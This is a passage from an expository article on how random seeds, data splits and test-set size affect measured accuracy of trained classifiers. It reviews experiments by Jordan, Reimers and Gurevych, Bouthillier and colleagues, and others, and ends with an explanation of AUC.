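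A linear model does not show this instability. Its loss has a single lowest point, so training reaches the same solution from any start, and one-bit changes altered none of its test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

Rounding does not always have such a large effect. In *The FID Lottery*, retraining with identical seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. *LODESTAR* (2026) trained a system that chooses between answers to a question. Changing the seed for the training data gave a standard deviation of 0.54 points, while a rerun with the same seed moved the average score by only 0.10. Training length may explain some of the difference. Keller Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment and found that the result depended on how long training lasted.

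### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* compared older classifiers with fine-tuned pretrained models over 100 seeds. The researchers also measured sampling error by resampling a single run's test results. The table shows accuracies on sentences from financial news, with standard deviations in points.

| Classifier | Average over 100 seeds | Standard deviation over seeds | Accuracy of the single run | Standard deviation from resampling the test set |
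|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 91 | 0.0 | 91 | 0.7 |
| Random forest | 96 | 0.1 | 96 | 0.5 |
| BERT | 88 | 6.5 | 96 | 0.5 |
| RoBERTa | 83 | 8.3 | 82 | 1.0 |
| XLNet | 78 | 10.0 | 64 | 1.1 |

The single BERT run beat the support vector machine by 5 points, with a sampling error of well under a point on either side, but over 100 seeds BERT is 3 points behind. A researcher with only the single run would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that BERT was better.

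The averages over 100 seeds are accurate to about a point, so the paper's conclusion that the scores of such models are "effectively unknown" is true only of single runs. The large standard deviations probably also reflect how often this training recipe fails. On a fake-news dataset, the single RoBERTa run had an average recall of exactly 50% on every resample of the test set, as would a model that gives every claim the same label. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the pretrained model T5 had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, while BART's was 10.9.

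Larger models can be just as unpredictable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. When they retrained one configuration with new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe, so they dropped five conclusions.

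Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation from training as about twice as large, but three runs are too few to establish that ratio. They estimate the standard deviation across runs at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval also assumes normally distributed scores, although two of the runs nearly agree and the third is far below them. The low run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so some of its lost points may reflect formatting rather than reasoning. Still, they calculate that detecting even their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per configuration, more than they had the resources to run.

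A confidence interval calculated from one run's test answers doesn't account for variation between training runs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on training sets of four sizes. With seed 42, the error fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and the 95% interval for one of these decreases excluded zero. With three new seeds, the average error was between 0.040 and 0.041 at every size, and the size with the lowest error was different for each seed.

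Other large models are much steadier. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B three times on ordinary text, and the standard deviation of its score was 0.21 points on school mathematics problems and 0.6 on a programming test. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Its standard deviation on a large sentence-comparison task was at most 0.14 points. Three runs can easily miss an occasional failure, so these results show only that failure was not frequent.

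The fine-tuning method can also change how much scores vary between seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying unsafe prompts, using the same 15 seeds for both, and the standard deviations differed fivefold. Sharing seeds gave both methods the same initial weights and order of examples but did not make the comparison more precise. The two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.36, which made the paired interval wider than the unpaired one. With only 15 seeds the true correlation could be zero, but the results show no sign of the strong positive correlation that would make shared seeds useful.

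### Equal accuracy from different predictions

Two runs can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 language tasks. For every pair of runs, they counted how often the two gave the same prediction and how often both were right.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 52 disagreements. Each run is right on about half of them, so the two accuracies are close, but the answer a user gets to one of those questions depends on the seed.

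Zhou and colleagues emphasise the example of MRPC, where they report an average accuracy of 90.3% but say that two runs were both right on only 52.3% of the examples. These figures cannot both be correct, because two runs that are each wrong on 9.7% of the examples must both be right on at least 80.6%. Their figures for the small dataset CB fail the same check. The results for BoolQ and most of the other tasks are consistent and support the paper's general point.

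### Whether the trained models really differ

If runs differ mainly in which examples they get wrong, a run's high score may be due to luck on this test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) argues that such luck explains most run-to-run variation in standard training.

Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.15. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so seeds that did well on one set of images had almost no advantage on the other.

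If a run's mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy across runs should be the sum of the variances for the individual images, divided by n², where n is the number of test images. Any excess means that some runs are better on images in general. From the excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 points.

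Jordan also derived a formula that predicts the variance for two-way classification without any repeated runs:

1. Let q be the share of runs that label a given example positive.
2. Assume that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among examples with q = 0.7, for instance, 70% really are positive.
3. A random run is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
4. For any one example, the variance of being right or wrong is q(1 − q), exactly half the error rate.
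5. Averaging over n examples with independent mistakes gives a variance of error rate/(2n).

On 511 two-way tasks made from the image dataset, the formula's predictions were very close to the measured values.

For an accurate classifier, this variance is about half the binomial sampling variance, error rate × (1 − error rate)/n. This fits well with Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as resampling the data.

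The formula predicts too much variation for Zhang and Wallace's network. Given an error rate of 18.8% on MR's 10,662 sentences, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.30 points, but the standard deviation across the 100 replications was 0.17. This is probably because step 2 fails. Calibrated runs would disagree with each other as often as they are wrong, but runs of this network seem to disagree much less. They all start from the same word2vec vectors, and they may all misclassify the same misleading sentences. RoBERTa-large behaves similarly on BoolQ, where it is wrong on 15% of questions but two runs disagree on only 5.2%.

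The calibration assumption is unnecessary if the disagreement rate d between two runs is known. For two labels, d equals the average of 2q(1 − q), so the variance is d/(2n) if mistakes are independent. Zhou and colleagues' results can be used to check this on text. In the table, QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Test examples | Disagreement between two runs | Predicted standard deviation | Observed |
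|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | about 5,460 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| RTE | 277 | 28.2% | 2.3 | 18.2 |

On QNLI and BoolQ, the limited test set can account for all the variation, so there is no sign that any run was better than another. On RTE, the observed variation is eight times the prediction. Accuracy there averaged 69.6%, about what three successful runs near 84% and two failed runs near 48% would give. The same model did average 84% on another benchmark's version of RTE.

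Failed runs are the first of two exceptions that Jordan describes. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. For the smaller model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For BERT-large, which is prone to failed runs, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation came from real differences between runs. Training many times and keeping the best run, as Dodge and colleagues suggest, therefore makes sense for BERT-large. It gains little for the smaller model, where the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

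Mosbach and colleagues' repaired recipe seems to move BERT-large much closer to the stable case. Its accuracy on RTE still had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, which they attribute to differences in how well the runs generalise. But Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points for an error rate of 33% on a test set of 278 examples, so most of the remaining variation may come from the test set's small size.

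The second exception is test data that differs from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracies was 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 points on sketches of the same objects. Jordan does not know why. If the same is true of text, classifiers that perform equally well on film reviews could differ noticeably on customer reviews.

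Jordan concludes that when training is stable, researchers can confidently run each configuration just once. This is reasonable for someone who needs one good model, since any run will do, but it does not follow for someone comparing two learning procedures by their test scores. Even if every run of a procedure has the same true accuracy, its measured accuracy varies between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points in Jordan's experiment. The difference between single runs of two such procedures would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. Averaging over more runs would reduce this.

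## Experiments on which comparison methods reach the right verdict

An experimenter needs a case with a known answer to count how often a comparison method reaches the wrong verdict. The simplest such case is comparing a procedure with itself, where any verdict that one side is better is an error.

### A procedure compared with itself

Reimers and Gurevych ran this experiment with sequence taggers, which label each word in a sentence instead of the sentence as a whole. A tagger might, for example, mark the names of people and places. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 taggers with the same code, settings and data but different random numbers. They randomly assigned half to "approach A" and half to "approach Ã", then compared them in pairs.

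For each pair they used a bootstrap test, which resamples the test data 10,000 times to judge whether the choice of test examples could explain the difference in score. At a threshold of p < 0.05, the test should find a significant difference in about 5% of the pairs. The table shows how often it found one. Scores are F1, and the second and third columns are in points.

| Task | Difference needed for significance | 95% of single-run differences were below | Significant, single runs | Significant, best of 50 runs | Significant, averages of 25 runs |
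|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 0.65 | 1.21 | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 1.97 | 4.32 | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.78 | 1.61 | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 0.60 | 1.12 | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% |
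| Events (TempEval 3) | 1.19 | 1.48 | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% |

With single runs, the test found a "significant" difference between identical procedures in 10.7% to 34.5% of comparisons. Its null hypothesis is that two trained taggers would do equally well on all text of this kind. Two runs of one procedure can produce taggers of different quality, and then a significant result is correct. But it doesn't show that the procedure behind the better tagger is also better.

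The table also gives a rough idea of how much the taggers really differ. If the choice of test data were the only source of variation, about 95% of the differences would be too small to be significant. On the ACE events task, the 95th percentile of the observed differences is 2.2 times the size needed for significance. By this estimate, real differences between taggers account for almost 80% of the variance on that task and about 35% on TempEval. In Jordan's experiments with image classifiers, by contrast, stable training produced runs with nearly equal true accuracy.

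### Choosing the best of 50 runs

To compare two procedures, researchers often train a network many times with each and report the test score of the run that did best on separate development data. This excludes failed runs but can still lead them to see a difference where none exists. Reimers and Gurevych compared the best of 50 runs with the best of another 50 runs of the same procedure, 1,000 times per task. A significance test found a difference in 9.4% to 29.1% of comparisons, depending on the task. Training more runs hardly helps, as the rate on English names was 21.7% with 50 runs per side and 21.1% with 100.

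The method fails because a development score is the tagger's true performance plus luck. Reimers and Gurevych describe two taggers that both score 78% on the development data. The first has a true performance of 80% and was unlucky, and the second has a true performance of 76% and was lucky. On the test data they score 81% and 75%. Because their development scores are equal, choosing between them on those scores is arbitrary, yet a rival that scores 79% on the test data would lose to the first and beat the second.

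In the real experiments, development scores predicted test scores poorly, with rank correlations ranging from −0.02 to 0.42. On the ACE events task, two taggers with the same development score could easily differ by up to 3.7 points on the test data. Reimers and Gurevych therefore recommend a development set about as large as the test set, although researchers often keep it small to save data for training.

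They add that support vector machines have the same problem once someone tunes them, even though their training is not random. Two settings may tie on the development data but differ on the test data, and chance decides which one the researcher keeps.

### Comparing averages

When Reimers and Gurevych compared averages of 25 runs per side, the false positive rate fell to between 4.6% and 5.2%, as it should. They used Welch's t-test, which calculates its standard error from the spread between runs and so includes variance that the bootstrap test leaves out. Averaging also shrinks the differences between identical procedures. On English names, 95% of these differences were below 0.83 points for single runs and below 0.26 points for averages of ten runs.

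All these runs used the same training, development and test data, so the 5% rate applies only to claims about that split. Reimers and Gurevych acknowledge that a procedure could win on one dataset and lose on another from the same source.

Reimers and Gurevych's earlier paper, *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, shows how replication can reverse a published result. Ma and Hovy had reported a score of 91.21 on English names and claimed a significant improvement over the 90.94 scored by Lample and colleagues' system. Reimers and Gurevych reran both programs with many seeds.

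| System | Published F1 | Seeds | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 |

The system by Lample and colleagues has the higher median and varies less. Ma and Hovy's published score is higher than the scores of all 86 reruns, so something other than the seed may have contributed to it. Development scores were again a poor guide to test scores. The Lample run with the best development score reached only 90.31 on the test data, while the run with the second-best reached 91.00.

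If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single run of the Lample system would beat a single run of Ma and Hovy's about 72% of the time. More than a quarter of researchers who ran each system once would therefore get the opposite ranking.

### The probability of outperforming

Bouthillier and colleagues propose using this kind of probability to decide which procedure is better. They define P(A > B) as the probability that A scores higher than B when the data split, the seeds and other arbitrary choices vary at random. To estimate it:

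1. Draw k random splits of the data, and train both procedures once on each.
2. Count the splits on which A scores higher, and divide by k.
3. Resample the k pairs many times to get a confidence interval for this proportion.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

A probability of 0.5 means neither procedure has an advantage. The lower limit guards against chance results, and 0.75 is meant to exclude advantages too small to matter. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from published improvements well on their five tasks, but they think the research community should set the threshold.

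The rule is more lenient than 0.75 suggests, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed it. With 50 pairs, 32 wins (64%) are enough, since the interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.77. With 500 pairs and the same win rate, the interval would run from about 0.60 to 0.68, and A would fail because the upper end is below 0.75. The rule can therefore accept a small advantage after a few runs and reject the same advantage after many.

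To measure error rates, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated scores from normal distributions, using the variances they had measured on their five tasks. They varied P(A > B), the true probability that A beats B, from 0.4 to 1 and applied three decision rules. A false positive is a verdict for A when A has no advantage, and a false negative is a failure to recognise A as better when P(A > B) is above 0.75.

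| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages of 50 runs, with a fixed margin | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs misses more real improvements than a single run does because of the margin, which was set at about two standard deviations of a single score to match the typical size of published improvements. If both procedures have independent, normally distributed scores with the same spread, A wins 75% of the time when its lead is about 0.95 standard deviations, and about 92% of the time when its lead is two. Averaging measures a lead of 1.5 standard deviations quite precisely, so the measured lead falls below the margin and the improvement is missed, whereas a single run sometimes exceeds the margin by chance.

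These results are evidence against using a fixed margin, but not against comparing averages. A t-test also compares averages, but it adjusts its margin to the variance and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs per side, the standard error of the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so a lead of 0.95 standard deviations would be almost five standard errors. The simulation did not include a t-test, which would have been a stronger alternative to compare with the proposed rule.

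In this simulation, Bouthillier and colleagues define true performance as the average over random splits of one dataset. A rule with a 5% false positive rate by that definition can have a higher rate when the claim is about new data from the same source.

The number of runs needed depends on how small an advantage the researcher wants to detect. For a true probability γ, with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, each procedure needs about

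N = ( (1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 (γ − 0.5)) )²

This gives 29 runs for a probability of 0.75, 181 for 0.6 and more than 700 for 0.55.

### Why more randomness gives a better average

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many arbitrary choices as possible between runs, because averaging does not remove the effect of a choice that all the runs share. If every run uses the same split, and that split happens to favour A by 0.3 points, the average of 100 runs still includes that advantage. With a new split for each run, these chance advantages tend to cancel.

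The systematic part of the error was about the same in designs that varied only the initial weights, only the data, or everything except the hyperparameter search. Varying more sources of variation helped because it made the scores of different runs less correlated.

Using a new seed and a new split for each run takes no extra compute, but repeating the search for good settings takes a lot. With k runs and T trials per search, a new search for every run requires training about k × T models, while one shared search requires about k + T. For 100 runs and 200 trials, that is 20,000 models against 300. In the experiments, searching again for every run took 51 times as long as sharing one search. The false negative rate of about 30% in the table is for the shared search. With a new search for every run, the proposed rule came close to the best possible one.

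They also advise giving both procedures the same splits and seeds in each pair, and pairing when in doubt. This is sound for splits but less certain for seeds, which showed no sign of a positive correlation in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*.

### Repeated cross-validation for choosing settings

*Using J-K-fold Cross Validation to Reduce Variance When Tuning NLP Models* (Moss, Leslie and Rayson, 2018) examines how random splits affect the choice of settings. Its method, J-K-fold cross-validation, runs K-fold cross-validation J times with new folds each time and averages the results. For example, 10-5-fold cross-validation runs 5-fold cross-validation ten times, which trains 50 models per setting.

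One experiment used 50,000 IMDB film reviews. It simulated a small dataset with 1,000 of them and used the other 49,000 to get a close estimate of each model's true accuracy. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the tuned setting was the share of features that a tree may consider at each step. Fifty values were tested with 5-fold cross-validation and the best was kept, and the whole process was repeated with 1,000 different sets of folds.

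The chosen value ranged from 0.03 to 0.4, most of the range they searched. The true accuracy of the resulting models ranged from about 71% to 73.5%, so a researcher could lose more than 2 points of accuracy through an unlucky division into folds. With 10-5-fold cross-validation, the worst result rose from 71.3% to 72.1%. The standard deviation of the estimated accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.23 points, close to the reduction by a factor of √10 expected from ten independent rounds.

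Moss and colleagues also asked how best to use a fixed number of trained models. The next table gives the standard deviation, in points, of the estimated accuracy after tuning. The two columns in each pair are based on the same number of trained models.

| Task | 1 × 10 folds | 2 × 5 folds | 2 × 10 folds | 4 × 5 folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random forest | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
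| News topics, support vector machine | 0.807 | 0.615 | 0.580 | 0.445 |
| Sentiment of tweets, neural network | 0.293 | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.205 |

Using fewer folds and more repetitions gave steadier estimates in every row. Fewer folds also mean smaller training sets, which lowers the estimated accuracy. Moss and colleagues argue that this matters little for tuning, on the assumption that every setting loses a similar amount of accuracy and so the ranking stays the same. They note that this assumption may sometimes fail. It could fail for settings that limit overfitting, since smaller training sets tend to need stronger limits.

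Repeating cross-validation can make choices steadier without always making them better. On the tweets, 10-fold cross-validation chose the width of the neural network almost at random between 30 and 90 units. Eight rounds of 5-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computing, usually led to a width of 70. But there were no spare tweets to serve as a reference, so the experiment does not show that 70 was right. The differences in accuracy between widths were probably small. For a part-of-speech tagger, where a reference was available, the worst choice by ordinary 10-fold cross-validation lost only 0.05 points, so repetition could bring little improvement.

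### Sample gain

Eve and colleagues measured how much repeated splitting improves an estimate of accuracy. They express the benefit as a "sample gain", which is the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise result. If n is the size of each test set and N is the size of the single test set that would match K splits, then

G = N / n

Measuring which comparison methods reach the right verdict takes far more data than a normal study has. One of the datasets in the experiments was 650,000 Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars.

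1. Set aside 600,000 reviews. A model's accuracy on these is almost exactly its true accuracy.
2. Draw a study set of 1,250 reviews, which represents the data an ordinary researcher would have.
3. Split the study set at random into 1,000 reviews for training and 250 for testing, and fine-tune a pretrained model. Repeat this with 20 different splits.
4. Subtract the average true accuracy of the 20 models from their average test accuracy. The result is the error of the cross-validation.
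5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 study sets, and compare the variance of the error with that of a single split tested on more and more reviews.

The table gives sample gains for Yelp and for simulated data, where training was cheap enough to allow 200 splits.

| Procedure | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Yelp) | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 | – |
| XLM-RoBERTa (Yelp) | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | – |
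| Qwen3-0.6B (Yelp) | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | – |
| Ridge regression (simulated) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees (simulated) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network (simulated) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Regression on random features (simulated) | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

For BERT, averaging over 20 splits was as precise as a single test on about 1,850 reviews, more than the whole study set contains. The 20 models make partly different mistakes, so averaging reduces their effect. Image classifiers trained on lymph node scans had similar gains, between 7.6 and 11.1 after 20 splits.

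Researchers who put a fifth of the data in each test set commonly stop after five folds, when they have tested every example once. In these experiments, going from 5 to 20 splits doubled the gain for BERT and tripled it for XLM-RoBERTa. But the gains on real data are rough estimates, and BERT's 95% interval after 20 splits runs from 5.2 to 11.1. Eve and colleagues also found that intervals from 50 study sets contain the right value only about 90% of the time, and that the estimates tend to be somewhat too high.

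A second experiment, on simulated data with 100 training examples, compared 20 new splits with 20 trainings on one split. Both required the same amount of training.

| Procedure | Gain from 20 trainings on one split | Gain from 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Regression on random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

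Retraining the neural network on one split helps about as much as doubling the test set, and almost all of that benefit comes from the first five trainings. Zhang and Wallace's design loses less than this because it tests every sentence in each pass.

A sample gain leaves out the error that comes from the choice of study set, which is an important one. Step 4 compares the test results with the true accuracy of the same 20 models, so the gain describes how precisely cross-validation measures those models. A different study set could have produced 20 better or worse ones. Eve and colleagues report that, for raw scores, this shared effect of the study set dominates the covariance between splits, which is typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the covariance in their sample gain. A gain of 7 therefore does not mean seven times as much evidence about how well the procedure works on new datasets.

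### When to stop splitting

Researchers cannot calculate the sample gain in an ordinary study, because they have no 600,000 spare reviews. Eve and colleagues offer a substitute, called redundancy, which uses only the models already trained:

1. Train on three random splits.
2. For each pair of splits, find the examples that were in both test sets.
3. Calculate how strongly the two models' errors on those examples correlate.
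4. Average the correlations and multiply by the share of the data used for testing.

The result estimates the redundancy r in the earlier formula for the gain from K splits, K/(1 + (K − 1)r). With 20 splits, the gain is about 4 if r is 0.2 and about 7 if r is 0.1.

They tested this in a preregistered study of 243 simulated combinations of data and procedure. None of the runs in the third with the highest redundancy had a gain of 8 or more after 20 splits. In the lowest third, 34% had a gain of at least 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, but low redundancy only means that continuing may help. Redundancy also ranked the gains well on the lymph-node scans, with a rank correlation of −0.90 over 36 combinations of network, training size and metric.

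The check becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 labelled examples, because the test sets then share too few of them. It also requires a metric that is an average over single examples, such as accuracy, so it does not work for AUC.

### BERT against XLM-RoBERTa

In another comparison from the Yelp experiment, with 3,000 training reviews, Eve and colleagues trained 1,000 BERT and 1,000 XLM-RoBERTa models, 20 of each for each of 50 study sets. BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy on the 600,000 spare reviews (p = 0.037), but XLM-RoBERTa did better in most comparisons of single runs.

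The averages put BERT first, but single splits usually favored XLM-RoBERTa, which came out ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of runs. Testing on more reviews did not help. The table shows how often each method agreed with the averages by putting BERT first.

| Method | Share of 50 study sets with BERT first |
|---|---|
| One split | 24% |
| One split, with extra test data | at most 18% |
| 5 splits | 30% |
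| 20 splits | 56% |

This happens because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes fails to learn. It beats BERT on most splits, but a few very low scores pull its average down. A larger test set measures a single XLM-RoBERTa model more precisely, and that model is usually a good one, so the comparison favors XLM-RoBERTa even more consistently.

Using 20 splits helps but is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose BERT always scores 58.5%, while XLM-RoBERTa scores 60% in 19 runs out of 20 and 20% in the other. XLM-RoBERTa's average is then 58%, half a point below BERT's, although it scores higher in 95% of single comparisons. Cross-validation ranks BERT first only if at least one split produces one of the 20% runs. The chance of that is 5% with one split, 23% with five and 64% with 20.

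The improvement from 24% to 56% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). But 56% is not much better than a coin flip, and with 50 study sets its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 69%. The reference ranking is also uncertain, because BERT's lead depends on how many XLM-RoBERTa runs happened to fail. With only 1,000 training reviews, BERT's lead was five times as large, and the order was right in 68% of cases with one split and 78% with 20 splits. That difference could be due to chance.

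The average shows which procedure gives more accurate models overall, including failures, while the share of wins shows which is more likely to give the better model in a single training run. Reimers and Gurevych had already defined "superior" in both ways and warned that the two definitions can favor different procedures when scores are skewed. Under Bouthillier and colleagues' rule, XLM-RoBERTa's win rate of 70% to 85% would usually make it the better procedure, but a precise enough comparison of averages would favor BERT.

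How much the average matters depends on what happens to a failed model. Someone who trains one classifier and checks it before use would notice a severe failure and retrain, so XLM-RoBERTa is the better choice for them. Dietterich's junk-mail filter retrains for each user without anyone checking, so failures reach users and the average matters more. Reporting the number of failed runs along with the average would help in both cases.

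### Finding the right order and proving it

Cross-validation often ranks two procedures correctly even when a significance test on the same scores finds no significant difference. Eve and colleagues studied this with three image classifiers on the lymph-node scans, at five training-set sizes. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the two networks differed significantly on the spare images. Eve and colleagues then applied Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t-test to the scores from each 20-split cross-validation.

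In nine of those 14 comparisons, the test did not detect the difference in any of the 50 runs. The contrast is clearest for WideResNet, the weakest of the three networks on the larger training sets. With 400 or 640 training images, 20 splits ranked it below both other networks in every run. The test detected these differences in 10% of runs with 400 images, and in 26% and 32% with 640.

The test rarely gives false positives. When Eve and colleagues compared a network with itself, the test found a difference in less than 3% of cases on average. Its weakness comes from the correction for overlapping data, and adding splits does not remove that correction. With 20 splits and a fifth of the data in each test set, one network's average lead has to be about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences across splits to reach significance. If those differences are normally distributed, that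 network has to score higher on about 87% of the splits.

More splits do improve the ranking itself, at least in simulation. Eve and colleagues compared ensembles of 2, 20 and 200 decision trees, for which more trees are always better, and measured how much data they needed to rank all three correctly 95% of the time. With ten splits, they needed about a tenth as much data as with one split, and with 100 splits, about 1/92 as much. The ensembles differed only in their number of trees and the simulated data had no noise, so the reduction could be much smaller for two different text classifiers.

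A non-significant result from one cross-validation is therefore weak evidence that two procedures are equally good. A researcher who must choose can reasonably take the one with the higher average over many splits, because that ranking is correct more often than the test reaches significance. Publishing a claim that it is better usually requires more labelled data, because larger test sets make the difference between the procedures vary less from split to split, while further splits of the same data do not.

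## AUC beside accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far used accuracy, which can make a useless classifier look good when one class is rare. Suppose 5% of the sentences in a dataset are ironic. A program that labels every sentence "not ironic" is 95% accurate but finds no irony. A classifier that finds 80% of the ironic sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others is 94.25% accurate, so it scores lower than the program that finds none.

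In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used essays by 11-year-olds to predict which of them would report depressive symptoms at 23. Only 6.9% did, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been 93.1% accurate. They used AUC rather than accuracy as their main metric. Error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is still very common. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which it made up about 97% of reported results.

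Runs with similar accuracy can also differ widely on a second metric. In *Persuasion Index*, the accuracy of the ten RoBERTa runs varied by only 2.2 points, but their recall, the share of positive examples that a classifier finds, averaged 59% with a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

### Counting pairs

A classifier usually computes a score for each sentence and flags those that score above a threshold, often 0.5. The table gives invented scores from three models for the same six sentences.

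| Sentence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ironic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 2, ironic | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 3, ironic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 4, not ironic | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 5, not ironic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 6, not ironic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |
| AUC | 8/9 | 6/9 | 8/9 |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows what happens as the threshold falls from high to low. The vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of ironic sentences that the model flags. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of other sentences that it flags. For model A:

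1. Above 0.9 the model flags nothing, so the curve starts at (0, 0).
2. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 and 0.8 adds two ironic sentences, and the curve rises to (0, 2/3).
3. Passing 0.7 adds a false alarm, and the curve moves right to (1/3, 2/3).
4. Passing 0.6 adds the last ironic sentence, and the curve rises to (1/3, 1).
5. Passing 0.4 and 0.2 adds the other two false alarms, and the curve ends at (1, 1).

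The area under this curve is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9. Counting pairs gives the same number. Three ironic and three other sentences make nine pairs, and model A scores the ironic sentence higher in all but one of them (sentence 3 against sentence 4). Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write this as

AUC = (1/(m₀m₁)) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1 if xᵢ < yⱼ, ½ if xᵢ = yⱼ, otherwise 0]

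where the xᵢ are the scores of the m₀ negatives and the yⱼ those of the m₁ positives. A collapsed network that gives every sentence the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, however rare the positives are.

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B gives its highest score to a sentence that isn't ironic, which puts three pairs in the wrong order. Someone who reads only the top-ranked sentence would prefer A. Model C's scores are exactly half of A's, so it ranks the sentences identically and has the same AUC. At a threshold of 0.5, C flags nothing and is right only half the time, but a threshold of 0.25 would make it as accurate as A. C has a higher AUC than B even though it is less accurate at 0.5.

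### The Irony dataset

Zhang and Wallace used AUC for the Irony dataset because few of its 16,006 sentences are ironic. They also discarded non-ironic sentences before training until the classes were the same size, which worked better for them than oversampling the ironic ones.

Balancing the classes makes a network overestimate how likely irony is. If 10% of sentences are ironic, balancing multiplies the odds by nine, so a sentence with a true probability of 10% gets a score of about 50%. On test data with the original proportions, a threshold of 0.5 would flag far too many sentences as ironic. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which the distortion does not change. If Zhang and Wallace balanced the test folds too, accuracy would also have been a reasonable choice, but they do not state whether they did. Kua and colleagues left their classes unbalanced,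 citing earlier work in which correcting the imbalance distorted the predicted risks without improving AUC.

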